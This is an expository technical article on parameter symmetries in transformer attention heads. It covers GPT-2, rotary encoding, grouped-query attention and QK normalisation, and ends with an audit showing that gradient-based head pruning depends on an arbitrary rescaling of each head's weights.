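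Tran and colleagues put x at the front of the sequence. If x goes at the end instead, the argument also covers GPT-2, where each position attends only to itself and earlier positions.

The sequence needs more than one copy of y. With a single copy, the weights of heads with s = 1 and s = −1 always add up to one, as do those of heads with s = 2 and s = −2, so one pair could cancel the other. With two or more copies this cannot happen, because the curves, extended to complex values of t, become infinite at different places. Sequences of three tokens are therefore long enough, well within GPT-2's limit of 1,024.

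For any matrix A, the OV matrices of the heads whose QK matrix is A therefore have the same sum in both layers. If the QK matrices within each layer are distinct and no OV matrix is zero, each head has the same QK and OV matrices as exactly one head in the other layer. M and N then follow from the factorisation argument.

GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token embedding before the first layer, so its treatment of word order doesn't restrict these changes. Tran and colleagues' 2026 paper covers the similar case of fixed sinusoidal position vectors, which only shift the inputs and preserve all the freedom of basis. Rotary encoding, however, removes most of that freedom in queries and keys.

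### A test on trained models

Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, reach the same answer for standard attention by a different method. They describe all infinitesimal changes that preserve the function. They also show that equivalent layers must have the same softmax weights up to the order of the heads, and that the changes to queries and keys are independent of those to values and outputs. They assume full-rank matrices and a property they call head-wise attention controllability.

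They also transformed the weights of pretrained GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Valid changes of basis preserved the outputs to within rounding error, while invalid transformations produced large errors. In the earlier 3-dimensional example, multiplying the query by M instead of M^-T gives (4, 2). The key is still (5, 6), so the score rises from 9 to 32.

The valid cases confirm that the algebra holds in a full model with biases, normalisation and MLPs. The invalid cases are weaker evidence, because they cover only the transformations that were tested. The claim that no other transformations leave the heads unchanged rests on the proofs.

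### How much of GPT-2 is redundant

Changes of head basis account for the 1,179,648 redundant dimensions of GPT-2 small counted in the first section. The count has no duplicates, because different choices of M always give different weights. In *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers*, Wang and Wang (2026) say that the symmetry group acts freely on generic parameters, which expresses the same property. The total is 4.2% of the 28.3 million weights in GPT-2 small's attention matrices and just under 1% of the whole model.

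Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention Is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, considers the usual design, in which H heads divide the width of the residual stream equally, so d_head = d_model / H. A layer then has 4 d_model² weights, of which 2H d_head² = 2 d_model² / H are redundant, a share of 1/(2H). The numbers for one layer with a width of 768 are as follows.

| Heads | d_head | Redundant dimensions | Share of attention weights |
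|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 768 | 1,179,648 | 50% |
| 6 | 128 | 196,608 | 8.3% |
| 12 | 64 | 98,304 | 4.2% |
| 24 | 32 | 49,152 | 2.1% |
| 768 | 1 | 1,536 | 0.07% |

Morrow suggests that this complicates the usual explanation of why several heads work better than one, which is that they can attend to different things at once. Several heads also put more of the stored weights to use. The two explanations could both be true, and Morrow does not argue that the second is the main one. The extra weights can matter only when there are few heads. Going from one head to six puts another 42% of a layer's attention weights to use, whereas going from 12 to 24 adds only 2% and halves the maximum rank of every QK and OV matrix.

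### Biases

GPT-2 adds a bias vector to each query, key and value, and another to the layer's output. With query and key biases b_Q and b_K, the score before scaling has four terms:

x^T W_QK y + b_Q^T W_K y + x^T W_Q^T b_K + b_Q^T b_K.

The last two terms don't contain y, so they add the same amount to the score of every source. Adding c to every score multiplies each exponential and their sum by e^c, so the softmax output doesn't change. Only these two terms contain the key bias b_K, so replacing it with any other vector has no effect.

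The query bias adds the term b_Q^T W_K y, which raises or lowers each source's attention score by the same amount for every attending position. The QK matrix and the vector W_K^T b_Q together fully describe how a GPT-2 head attends. This vector has 768 entries and is the same in every head basis.

The value bias b_V affects the layer's output, but its effect can't be assigned to a particular head. Because the softmax weights sum to one, each head adds its own constant vector W_O b_V at every position, whatever the text. The layer's output bias b_O is also a constant added at every position. The output depends only on the sum of b_O and all 12 heads' W_O b_V, so b_O could absorb the heads' terms without changing the output. An analysis that attributes W_O b_V to a head is therefore describing how training happened to divide one constant vector.

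In GPT-2 small, these two facts make 768 key biases and 768 value biases redundant in each layer, 18,432 in all. Morrow checked the claim about keys by training a small transformer on Shakespeare for 5,000 steps, in four runs with different optimiser settings. In every run, the gradient of the key biases was numerically zero, while the gradient of the query biases was small but not zero.

### The direction that layer normalisation removes

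Before a residual vector reaches a head in GPT-2, layer normalisation subtracts the mean of its 768 coordinates from each of them and rescales the result to a fixed length. It then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. If the gains and biases are folded into the neighbouring weights, as TransformerLens can do, the coordinates of every vector that a head receives sum to zero. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (van Nierop, 2024) describes these inputs as lying on a sphere inside the space perpendicular to the all-ones vector.

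In GPT-2, the QK and OV matrices themselves can change in some ways without affecting what a head computes. Let 1 be the all-ones vector and c any vector of 768 numbers. Adding c 1^T to the QK matrix changes the score by (x^T c)(1^T y), which is zero because the coordinates of y sum to zero. Adding 1 c^T also leaves the score unchanged, because the coordinates of x sum to zero. Adding c 1^T to the OV matrix has no effect either.

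The OV matrix can also change on its output side without affecting the model's predictions. Adding 1 c^T to it shifts the head's output by the same amount in all 768 coordinates of the residual stream. Every later layer of GPT-2, like the final prediction, takes its input from the stream through a normalisation step that subtracts the mean, which removes the shift.

For one head, this adds 64 redundant numbers in each of the four matrices, or 36,864 in all of GPT-2 small. Including the biases, the total is 55,296, less than 5% of the number that changes of head basis contribute. These components could still affect a comparison between two heads more than their small number suggests. The model's predictions don't limit their size, so two QK matrices could appear very different because of a difference along a direction that no input contains.

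When Tran and colleagues match heads from two networks, they remove part of this difference by subtracting from each row of a QK matrix the mean of that row. They justify this by noting that softmax is unchanged when every score shifts by the same amount, but that isn't enough. The subtraction lowers the score of source y by an amount proportional to the mean of y's coordinates, so the shift is the same for all sources only if they have the same mean. Layer normalisation guarantees this once its gains are folded into the weights.

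Another reason to fold the LayerNorm gains into the weights is that the QK matrix computed from the stored weights can change even when the model's outputs don't. This happens, for example, if someone doubles one gain and the learned bias for the same coordinate, then halves the matching column of W_Q, W_K and W_V in every head of the layer. The QK matrix computed from the folded weights stays the same.

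### Duplicate and rank-deficient heads

If two heads have the same QK matrix, they attend identically, and their combined output depends only on the sum of their OV matrices. That sum can be split into any two matrices of rank 64 or less without changing the output. Placing the two W_O matrices side by side and stacking the two W_V matrices gives one factored matrix with an inner dimension of 128. A 128 by 128 change of basis on this inner dimension can mix values from the two heads and still leave the output unchanged. These changes of basis have 16,384 dimensions, compared with 8,192 for two distinct heads.

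*Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) includes a proposition that different sets of parameters can produce the same multi-head function, even when each head stores its QK matrix as a single merged matrix. A layer with one head doesn't have this ambiguity.

The factorisation argument fails when a weight matrix lacks full rank. If W_V is zero, the head outputs nothing, and all 49,152 entries of W_O can take any values. W_Q and W_K can also take any values, because it makes no difference where the head attends. In a less extreme case, the rows of W_K span only 63 of the 64 dimensions of key space. The keys then have no component along one direction, so changes to W_Q that alter the queries only along that direction don't affect the attention scores. Most of these changes can't be produced by any invertible M.

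Exact duplicates and exact rank deficiency have probability zero at random initialization, and training is unlikely to produce either. Approximate cases still matter in practice. If two heads attend almost identically, moving part of an OV matrix from one to the other changes the outputs only slightly, so two models' outputs could agree to several decimal places even though their OV matrices are quite different.

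### What a whole model's behaviour leaves open

The theorem compares single layers that receive the same inputs. A whole model has one more continuous freedom, because we can also rotate its residual stream. Let R be a rotation that fixes the all-ones vector. Suppose we replace every residual vector x with Rx, from the embeddings onwards, and adjust each matrix that reads from the stream or writes to it. The predictions stay the same, because normalisation commutes with R once the gains are folded in. But every QK matrix becomes R W_QK R^T, and every OV matrix becomes R W_OV R^T. This changes the matrices' individual entries but preserves their singular values and eigenvalues.

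Van Nierop counts 767 × 766 / 2 = 293,761 dimensions of such rotations for GPT-2 small, and adds them to the 1,179,648 from the heads for a total of 1,473,409. These rotations require a small change to the architecture, because GPT-2 uses one table both to embed tokens and to predict them, and folding in the last set of gains means the two uses need separate tables. In *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries*, Wang and Wang describe the symmetries of a complete model as the product of those of its layers, which includes changes within individual layers but not a rotation applied across all of them.

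The theorem also assumes that the two layers agree on arbitrary vectors. Its proof moves y along a straight line, which normalisation doesn't allow, and a layer of GPT-2 receives only the vectors that earlier layers produce from text. If some direction v never occurs in those vectors, adding c v^T to a QK matrix would have no observable effect when the model runs on text, just as with the all-ones vector. Two models could therefore agree on every document in a test set and still have different products, even after a researcher has matched their heads and aligned their residual streams.

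## Rotary positions and shared keys in Llama-style models

In GPT-2, the product W_Q^T W_K and the query bias determine how a head attends. Meta's Llama models, and most open models built like them, rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on position, and in most of them several heads share one set of keys and values. Some newer models also rescale every query and key to a standard length. All three differences from GPT-2 reduce the freedom to choose a head basis. With rotation or rescaling, W_Q^T W_K also no longer determines the scores.

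### One matrix for each distance

Rotary position encoding (RoPE) groups the d_head coordinates of a query or key into pairs and treats each pair as a point in a plane. At position n, it rotates the point in plane j clockwise by an angle nθ_j. The frequency θ_j differs between planes and, in the original design, equals 10,000^(−2(j−1)/d_head) radians per token, for j from 1 to d_head/2. With d_head = 128, the fastest of the 64 planes completes a turn every 6.3 tokens, and the slowest takes about 54,000 tokens.

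Let R(n) be the d_head by d_head matrix that turns every plane counterclockwise through its angle for n positions. A query at position m becomes R(m)^T W_Q x, and a key at position n becomes R(n)^T W_K y. Turning forward by m positions and back by n is the same as turning by m − n, so the score before scaling is

x^T W_Q^T R(m) R(n)^T W_K y = x^T W_Q^T R(t) W_K y, with t = m − n.

The head now has a different matrix for every distance t. At t = 0 the matrix is W_Q^T W_K, but this happens only when a token attends to itself. Then x and y are the same vector, so only the symmetric part of the matrix affects the score, as Tran and colleagues point out. W_Q^T W_K, which governs all of a GPT-2 head's attention, therefore directly sets only each token's score with itself in a RoPE head.

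### The changes of basis that survive

Changing the head basis by M turns the matrix for distance t from W_Q^T R(t) W_K into W_Q^T M^-1 R(t) M W_K. If W_Q and W_K have rank d_head, the two are equal only if M^-1 R(t) M = R(t), or equivalently M R(t) = R(t) M. So M must commute with the rotation for every distance to leave all of these matrices unchanged.

To find all such M, we divide M into 2 by 2 blocks. Let M_jk be the block that maps plane k into plane j, and let R_j(t) be the rotation of plane j.

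1. Commuting requires R_j(t) M_jk = M_jk R_k(t) for every pair of planes. This must hold for t = 1, and also for t = −1, because a matrix that commutes with a rotation commutes with its inverse.
2. Add those two equations. A rotation plus its inverse is the identity matrix times twice the cosine of the angle, so 2 cos(θ_j) M_jk = 2 cos(θ_k) M_jk.
3. The frequencies are all different and lie between 0 and 1 radian, so their cosines differ too. M_jk must therefore be zero whenever j and k differ, which means that M cannot mix planes.
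4. Within one plane, a block with rows (a, b) and (c, d) commutes with the rotation only if d = a and b = −c. Such a block is a rotation combined with a scaling by √(a² + c²).

M therefore has two free numbers per plane, an angle and a scale, so each head has d_head free numbers instead of d_head², or 128 instead of 16,384 when d_head is 128. Values never pass through R, so N can still be any invertible matrix. If two planes had the same frequency, step 3 would fail and M could mix them. The two planes would then have eight free numbers between them instead of four, by a formula in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026).

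Tran and colleagues prove that RoPE attention has no other such freedom except reordering the heads. They assume that the weights are full rank, that no head's family contains a zero matrix, and that no two heads have the same family. Two heads may share W_Q^T W_K, the matrix at distance zero, if their matrices differ at some other distance. Wang and Wang arrive at the same set of changes for Llama and Qwen models.

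The 3-dimensional head from the first section has d_head = 2, so it has a single plane. The table compares its original basis with one permitted change (a 45-degree rotation with a scale of √2) and with the M from the first section.

| | Original basis | M with rows (1, −1), (1, 1) | M with rows (1, 1), (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query of x | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | (3, −1) |
| Key of y | (2, 3) | (−1, 5) | (5, 6) |
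| Score with no rotation | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Score after a quarter turn | −7 | −7 | −23 |
| Cosine of the angle between query and key | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.36 |

All three versions have the same W_Q^T W_K, but the last one attends differently as soon as the tokens are some distance apart.

*FPTQuant* (van Breugel, Bondarenko and colleagues, 2025) notes that two earlier methods made this mistake. They rescaled each query and key coordinate separately, which is harmless in GPT-2 but changes the output of a RoPE model. *FPTQuant* instead merges one rotation and one scale per plane into the weights of Llama-type models to make them easier to store at low precision. Its theorem as stated also allows reflections, but a remark in the appendix rules them out, as step 4 requires.

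### What a key coordinate now means

Let Q_j and K_j be the two rows of W_Q and W_K that belong to plane j, and let J be a quarter turn, with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). A rotation by an angle α is cos(α) I + sin(α) J, so the score splits into a sum over planes:

score = Σ_j [cos(tθ_j) x^T C_j y + sin(tθ_j) x^T S_j y],

where C_j = Q_j^T K_j and S_j = Q_j^T J K_j.

Cosines and sines of different frequencies are linearly independent, so the scores at enough distances determine every C_j and S_j. These matrices are the invariants of a RoPE head. With d_head = 128 there are 64 of each, all of rank at most 2. The C_j add up to W_Q^T W_K, so that product is still an invariant, but it no longer describes the head completely. In the example, x^T C y is 9 and x^T S y is −7, so the score after a turn by α is 9 cos(α) − 7 sin(α).

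A researcher can now say which plane a piece of information uses. If a head's keys record plural nouns in a plane that turns once every 6.3 tokens, they do so under every equivalent set of weights. The two axes within the plane still have no meaning, because M can rotate them. Two keys can be meaningfully compared within the same plane, since the angle between them and the ratio of their lengths don't depend on the basis.

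Comparisons of whole keys can still be misleading because each plane can be rescaled separately. Suppose a head has two planes and the keys (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, −1, 0), which are perpendicular. Tripling the first plane of every key and dividing the first plane of every query by three leaves all scores unchanged, but raises the cosine between the two keys from 0 to 0.8. Yao and colleagues apply this point to KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity. Two models with identical outputs could therefore discard different tokens. Yao and colleagues suggest comparing keys instead by the mean squared difference between the scores the keys receive from actual queries, which is the same in every basis.

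Biases also behave differently under RoPE. A key bias b_K has no effect in GPT-2, but in a RoPE head it adds x^T W_Q^T R(t) b_K to the scores, which varies with distance. A query bias adds a further term, b_Q^T R(t) b_K. A key bias can therefore make a head attend more to tokens at certain distances, whatever those tokens are.

### Whether RoPE attention can compute more functions

Tran and colleagues conclude from the smaller symmetry group that RoPE attention can represent a strictly larger class of functions than standard attention. They offer this as a theoretical reason for RoPE's popularity. The class is larger in dimension, but it does not include every function that standard attention can represent.

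RoPE leaves less redundancy in the query and key weights, so the same number of weights produces a family of functions with more dimensions. For a head the size of GPT-2's, these weights have 98,304 − 64 = 98,240 effective dimensions with RoPE and 94,208 without, a difference of about 4%.

But the larger family of RoPE heads doesn't contain the family of standard heads. A standard head gives the same x and y the same score at any distance. In a RoPE head, every term of the sum over planes oscillates around zero as the distance grows, so the average score over many distances tends to zero. A RoPE score that is the same at every distance must therefore be zero. The same holds for differences between scores, which are all that softmax depends on. So if the text can be arbitrarily long, no single RoPE head can reproduce a standard head that distinguishes between tokens.

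Under mild conditions, no sum of RoPE heads, however many, equals a standard head with a nonzero output. This follows from Tran and colleagues' general theorem, which also covers heads whose matrix is the same at every distance. Standard attention can't reproduce RoPE's dependence on distance, so neither class contains the other.

The extra dimensions are also easy to get without RoPE. Raising d_head from 64 to 67 would give a standard head 98,423 dimensions, slightly more than RoPE does. The ability to use relative distance seems to explain RoPE's success better than the number of dimensions does.

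A RoPE head can be nearly insensitive to distance over a limited context if it uses slowly rotating planes. The slowest plane of a 128-dimensional head turns by only 14 degrees across 2,048 tokens.

### Predicting induction heads from rotary weights

Bento used this dependence on distance to search for induction heads, the heads that continue repeated text. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, defines a number ρ for each head:

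ρ = average over t of ||W_Q^T (R(t) − I) W_K||_F² / ||W_Q^T W_K||_F²,

where t takes the values 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to the context length. The numerator measures how far the matrix for distance t differs from the matrix for distance zero. Both norms depend only on the C_j and S_j, so ρ is the same in every permitted head basis. If ρ is zero, the scores don't vary with distance at any of the sampled values of t.

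The result depends largely on how fast the planes rotate. For a head that uses a single plane, with two perpendicular query rows of equal length and a context of 2,048 tokens, ρ is about 2.0 if the plane is the fastest and about 0.006 if it is the slowest plane of a 128-dimensional head.

Bento computed ρ for every head in four models and compared it with an induction score measured on repeated sequences of random tokens. The Spearman correlation between the two, which is −1 when their rankings are exactly opposite, was negative in all four models.

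| Model | Spearman correlation | Where the ten strongest induction heads fall |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −0.74 | Lowest 14% of ρ |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | −0.71 | Lowest 7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.55 | Lowest 17% |
| Mistral-7B | −0.59 | Lowest 30% |

The direction makes sense, because an induction head has to match a token wherever it appeared earlier. The measure helps narrow a search because it can be computed without any text and without running the model. It can't identify an induction head by itself, because many heads with low ρ do something else. Bento describes ρ as a measure of capacity rather than use, because a head with high ρ could still be unaffected by position on a particular input. He also calls low ρ necessary for induction, but correlations in four models can't support a claim that strong.

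Another weakness is that ρ can change when every score for a given query shifts by the same amount, even though such shifts don't change the softmax output. Bento expects weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, to keep these irrelevant components small, but he doesn't measure them. ρ also doesn't account for biases, which all four models lack.

Bento tried one application of ρ, using it to choose which heads to modify with YaRN, a method that adjusts RoPE's frequencies so that a model can read longer texts. On texts of 512 tokens, applying YaRN to all heads of Mistral-7B raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 7.63 to 19.37. Applying it only to the half of the heads with the highest ρ raised perplexity to 12.92. Modifying any half of the heads might do less damage than modifying all of them, and Bento reports no comparison with a random half. The test also stayed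 within the model's original context length, so it doesn't show whether the selective version helps with longer texts.

### One basis for a whole group

A model that generates text stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them. Grouped-query attention (GQA) saves memory by giving several query heads the same keys and values. Llama 3 8B, for example, has 32 query heads in each layer but eight key heads and eight value heads, so every four query heads share one key head and one value head.

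If the shared key matrix W_K becomes M W_K, all four query matrices must become M^-T W_Q with the same M. Replacing W_V with N W_V requires multiplying all four output matrices by N^-1. Morrow shows that the query and key transformations in a group can't differ in any other way. In effect, the group has one large factored matrix whose left factor is the four W_Q^T stacked vertically and whose right factor is W_K.

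Studies of narrower sets of changes find the same reduction. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) reports that the freedom to multiply keys by a number and divide queries by the same number falls from one number per head to one per group, and that RoPE does not remove this freedom. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) proves the corresponding result for rotations in attention without RoPE.

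The next table counts the free dimensions in one layer with 32 query heads, eight key groups and d_head = 128.

| Design | Queries and keys | Values and outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | 32 × 128² = 524,288 | 32 × 128² = 524,288 | 1,048,576 |
| RoPE only | 32 × 128 = 4,096 | 524,288 | 528,384 |
| GQA only | 8 × 128² = 131,072 | 8 × 128² = 131,072 | 262,144 |
| RoPE and GQA | 8 × 128 = 1,024 | 131,072 | 132,096 |

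Together, RoPE and GQA cut the query-key freedom by a factor of 512 and the value-output freedom by a factor of four. With a residual stream 4,096 wide, the redundant share of a layer's attention weights falls from 1.6% to 0.3%, and over 99% of the remaining redundancy is in the values and outputs. Morrow reports an eightfold reduction for the queries and keys of Llama 2 70B, which has 64 query heads and eight groups, but that counts only GQA. With RoPE included, the query-key freedom falls from 1,048,576 dimensions to 1,024.

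Sharing keys also makes some comparisons between heads meaningful. If two GPT-2 heads produce the same query vector for a token, the match is meaningless because each head has its own basis. Heads in a group share keys, so a change of basis applies the same matrix to all their queries, and queries that are equal in one basis are equal in every basis.

### Models that normalise queries and keys

Queries and keys can grow longer during training, raising the scores until softmax puts almost all its weight on one token, which can make training unstable. Query-key normalisation (QK-Norm) prevents this by fixing the lengths of the queries and keys. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (Tao, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) lists OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 among the open models that use it.

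In the per-head version, the model divides each query and key by the root mean square of its coordinates, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. RoPE follows. Let G_Q and G_K be the diagonal matrices of query and key gains. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the score after the usual division by √d_head is

√d_head × x^T (W_Q^T G_Q R(t) G_K W_K) y / (|W_Q x| |W_K y|).

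The denominator contains the lengths of the query and key before normalisation, which depend on W_Q^T W_Q and W_K^T W_K and aren't determined by W_Q^T W_K. The bottom row of the table for the 3-dimensional head shows the effect at distance zero. With all gains equal to one, the score is √2 times the cosine, so the M from the first section lowers it from 1.12 to 0.52 without changing W_Q^T W_K. For a fixed query, dividing by |W_Q x| scales all scores equally, but |W_K y| differs between sources, so dividing by it can change which source scores highest.

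To find the remaining freedom, suppose that replacing W_Q with A W_Q and W_K with B W_K leaves every score unchanged.

1. Any query and key that scored zero must still score zero. This is possible for all of them only if the numerator changes by a constant factor.
2. The denominator must then change by the same factor for every query and key. So A multiplies the length of every query by one number, and B does the same for keys. Each is a rotation or reflection times an overall scale.
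3. If all gains are equal, A and B must contain the same rotation, and it must commute with RoPE. That leaves one angle per plane. Separate scales for different planes are no longer possible, because they would change a vector's length by an amount that depends on its direction.
4. With learned gains, the rotation of a plane survives only if the plane's two query gains have the same size and its two key gains do too. Training sets each gain separately, so they will generally differ. The only change left within a plane is then to flip the signs of both its coordinates, in queries and keys alike.

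Normalisation cancels each of the two overall scales in step 2, so they are independent, and doubling W_K no longer requires halving W_Q. Van Breugel and colleagues state that their transform, with one rotation and one scale per plane, remains valid under this normalisation if it has no gains. By step 3, this is true of the rotations but not of scales that differ between planes.

The gains also have some freedom. In *Shortcut Before Circuit* (2026), for example, the model has one gain vector for all the queries in a layer and one for all the keys. Multiplying the query gains in any plane by a number and dividing the key gains in that plane by the same number has no effect. The layer with 32 query heads and eight key groups therefore has 40 overall scales, one for each query head and key group, and 64 of these gain rescalings, one for each plane. That gives queries and keys 104 dimensions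 of freedom, compared with 1,024 for RoPE and GQA alone. Values and outputs keep all 131,072 of their dimensions.

Unequal gains therefore make each query and key coordinate identifiable up to sign, which it is not in GPT-2 or Llama. In Elhage and colleagues' terms, these vectors have a privileged basis. This does not establish whether training aligns recognisable features with those coordinates.

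OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 use a different version of QK-Norm, which computes one root mean square over the queries of all heads in a layer and another over the keys. Larger queries in one head then lower the scores in every other head, so the heads no longer run independently. If a layer's heads are spread over several GPUs, the GPUs have to exchange data before they can compute any scores. *SwiftQK* (Kim, Han and Kim, 2026) measured how this affects speed. On four GPUs, dividing each layer in this way was 36.2% faster than giving each GPU different layers for the original OLMo, which has no QK-Norm, but only 7.5% faster for OLMo 2 and 12.0% faster for OLMo 3.

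Normalisation also discards information that models without it use. Tao and colleagues took trained models with 190 million parameters and swapped the lengths of keys between texts without changing their directions. The loss rose by 0.188 in the standard model but by only 0.00012 in the one with QK-Norm, whose keys had nearly equal lengths. The 0.188 figure depends on the head basis, because rescaling a plane changes key lengths without changing the model's output. Still, losing this information seems to do little harm. At 7 billion parameters, the validation loss was 2.90 with QK-Norm and 2.89 without it.

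Tao and colleagues propose an alternative, QK-MAP, which reached 2.86. It passes the residual vector through a learned projection, takes the sines and cosines of the results, and computes queries and keys from those. The sines and cosines form a vector of fixed length, so the model doesn't need to normalise the queries and keys afterwards. The matrices W_Q^T R(t) W_K again determine every score as a function of the sines and cosines, and each plane regains its free angle and scale.

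## A pruning audit in which identical models lost different heads

Rotary encoding and shared keys remove most of the freedom in a head's queries and keys, but they still allow rescaling. Multiplying a head's queries by a number c and its keys by 1/c leaves every attention score the same, as long as heads that share keys also share c. In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Bum Jun Kim used this rescaling to test a common method for choosing which heads to prune. Kim made pairs of models with identical predictions, ranked the heads in each model by the size of their gradients, and deleted the lowest-ranked ones, which often differed between the two models. In one pair, accuracy after pruning was 50.92% for one model and 94.84% for the other.

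### Why gradients depend on the head basis

The gradient of a weight is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. Training algorithms use gradients to adjust the weights. Researchers also treat them as a measure of importance, assuming that a head with large gradients matters more to the loss.

Suppose first that a head's query and key weights are single numbers, a and b, and that the loss depends only on ab. If the loss rises by z per unit of ab, its gradient is zb with respect to a and za with respect to b. Replacing a with ca and b with b/c leaves ab unchanged, but the gradients become zb/c and cza.

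The same happens with matrices. Let Z hold the gradients of the loss with respect to the entries of W_QK. By the chain rule,

gradient of W_Q = W_K Z^T, and gradient of W_K = W_Q Z.

Multiplying W_Q by c and W_K by 1/c doesn't change Z, which depends only on their product. The gradient of each matrix contains the other matrix as a factor, so this rescaling divides the gradient of W_Q by c and multiplies the gradient of W_K by c. The value and output matrices behave the same way.

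Let g_Q and g_K be the Frobenius norms of the two gradients. After rescaling, the head's combined score is

S(c) = √(g_Q² / c² + c² g_K²).

The score has a minimum of √(2 g_Q g_K) and no maximum. A head with g_Q = 3 and g_K = 4 scores 5 in its original basis, but 40 with c = 10.

Kim proves that rescaling can therefore produce any ranking of the heads if each head has its own c and no gradient is zero. The proof shows how to rescale the heads to get a chosen ranking.

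1. Choose a number T larger than every head's minimum score.
2. Set a target of T + 1 for the head that should come last, T + 2 for the next, and so on.
3. For a head with target s, solve g_K² u² − s² u + g_Q² = 0 and set c = √u. A positive solution exists because s is above the head's minimum.

On one layer of DistilBERT, a small language model, this recipe exactly reversed the ranking of 12 heads using scales between 0.159 and 4.53, and no prediction changed. With grouped-query attention, the theorem applies to whole groups rather than single heads.

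### The audit

Each test began with a trained model and a copy in which every head of one layer had a different scale. After checking that both versions made the same predictions, Kim computed their gradients and compared the resulting rankings.

The main set of 66 audits covers fine-tuned versions of BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA on four tasks from GLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tests. Each audit rescaled either the queries and keys or the values and outputs of 12 heads, by factors from 0.125 to 10, and computed the gradients from 128 examples. The median overlap between the two versions' top three heads was one third, or one shared head.

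Two random sets of three heads out of 12 also have a median overlap of one. But the rankings did keep some information. In larger follow-up runs with the same range of scales, the average overlap for each model and task was between 0.36 and 0.51, compared with 0.25 by chance.

Kim then rescaled every layer of the GLUE models, ranked all their heads together and deleted the lowest 15%. The largest difference between the original and rescaled versions was in an ELECTRA model that classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, with 95.18% accuracy before pruning. Pruning removed 22 of the 144 heads from each version, and 18 of these were the same. The original version lost all 12 heads in its last layer, and its accuracy fell to 50.92%, the same as that of a DistilBERT model before any training on the task. The rescaled version kept two heads in its last layer, and its accuracy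 was 94.84%.

The bad ranking came from the untouched model, so this case does not show that rescaling spoiled a good one. Raw gradient size poorly predicted which heads ELECTRA could lose, even in the basis that training had produced.

The audits of other model types gave similar overlaps. The last column of the table shows the largest difference between the two versions after each had lost three heads from one layer. The removed heads were the three highest-ranked in the first two rows and the three lowest-ranked in the others.

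| Model and task | Audits | Median overlap of top three heads | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-type models on GLUE | 66 | 1/3 | 10.05 points of accuracy |
| Vision transformer on CIFAR-10 images | 24 | 1/3 | 2.8 points of accuracy |
| GPT-2 medium on Wikipedia text | 48 | 1/3 | 3.17 points of perplexity |
| GPT-2 large on Wikipedia text | 72 | 1/3 | 0.21 points of perplexity |
| TinyLlama 1.1B on Wikipedia text | 44 | 1/2 | 1.53 points of perplexity |

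In the GPT-2 medium case, the two three-head lists did not overlap. Pruning the heads on the original version's list raised perplexity from 46.75 to 46.92, while pruning those on the other list raised it to 50.09, so this time the original basis gave the better choice.

Rescaling also affected two other uses of gradients. Some privacy-preserving training methods shrink an example's gradient if it exceeds a threshold, and rescaling changed which examples were over it in a median of 20.8% of cases. Researchers also sometimes use gradient size to prune the inner coordinates of LoRA adapters, which are small factored updates added to a trained model. In six trained adapters, the quarter of coordinates selected for deletion differed between equivalent versions, although the median difference in accuracy was at most 0.34 points.

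### Whether trained weights have a natural scale

One objection to the audit is that nobody downloads a model whose heads have been multiplied by 10, and Kim's own measurements strengthen it. In eight public models, rescaling by factors between 0.837 and 1.077 was enough to equalize the norms of each head's two weight matrices. Fine-tuning DistilBERT for three epochs left the median and maximum imbalance unchanged to three decimal places. If training always ends near the same scale, ranking heads by raw gradients is at least consistent.

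The results for milder scales are therefore more relevant to ordinary models. With scales from 0.5 to 2, the average top-three overlap in DistilBERT was 0.787, compared with 0.512 for scales from 0.125 to 10. Even the milder range is several times wider than the natural one. The consequences also varied by task. With the lowest-ranked 15% of RoBERTa's heads removed, the two versions differed by 17.89 points at recognising paraphrases but by less than half a point at classifying sentiment.

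One experiment gives a rough idea of how much the imbalances found in published weights matter. Kim removed 28 heads from the paraphrase model in four rounds, once with the published weights and once after equalising the norms. Accuracy was 89.22% and 88.24% respectively, a difference of four examples out of 408. The natural imbalance evidently changed which heads were removed but had little effect on accuracy.

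Equal norms are also a weak test of whether a head is in a natural basis. They impose one constraint per head, while a change of basis in a GPT-2 head has 4,096 free parameters. Two factors can have the same norm and very different Gram matrices.

Kim replies that the weights users receive have often been changed since training. Quantisation and compression tools routinely rewrite a model in an equivalent form, and a pruning step may follow. *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (2026), for example, describes compression that may apply any invertible change to the basis of values and outputs. This is a good reason to check a chain of tools, but it doesn't show how large the problem is. The tools Kim cites mostly rescale or rotate weights between layers rather than within a head, although FPTQuant, discussed in the previous section, does rescale queries against keys. The audit also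 does not measure the imbalance that such tools leave behind.

Yao and colleagues consider a more general version of the objection, that a trained model is one specific set of weights, so its geometry is a fact about that model. They accept this, but point out that the fact concerns both the weights and the training procedure. Generalising from it requires showing that it recurs across training runs. Pruning a single model only requires a ranking that works on that model, but the ELECTRA ranking failed even this test.

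### Scores that give both versions the same answer

Many head-importance scores don't have this problem. *Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data* (2026) uses a common one, which multiplies a head's output by the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. A change of basis turns an averaged value vector v into Nv and its gradient g into N^-T g, so the dot product g^T v stays the same. The score is unchanged only if it sums the coordinates before taking the absolute value. If it takes absolute values first, separate rescalings of the coordinates still don't affect it, but rotations can. Kim audited the gradients of the weights themselves and notes that the rescaling cancels in product scores, so the audit is not evidence against pruning methods that use them.

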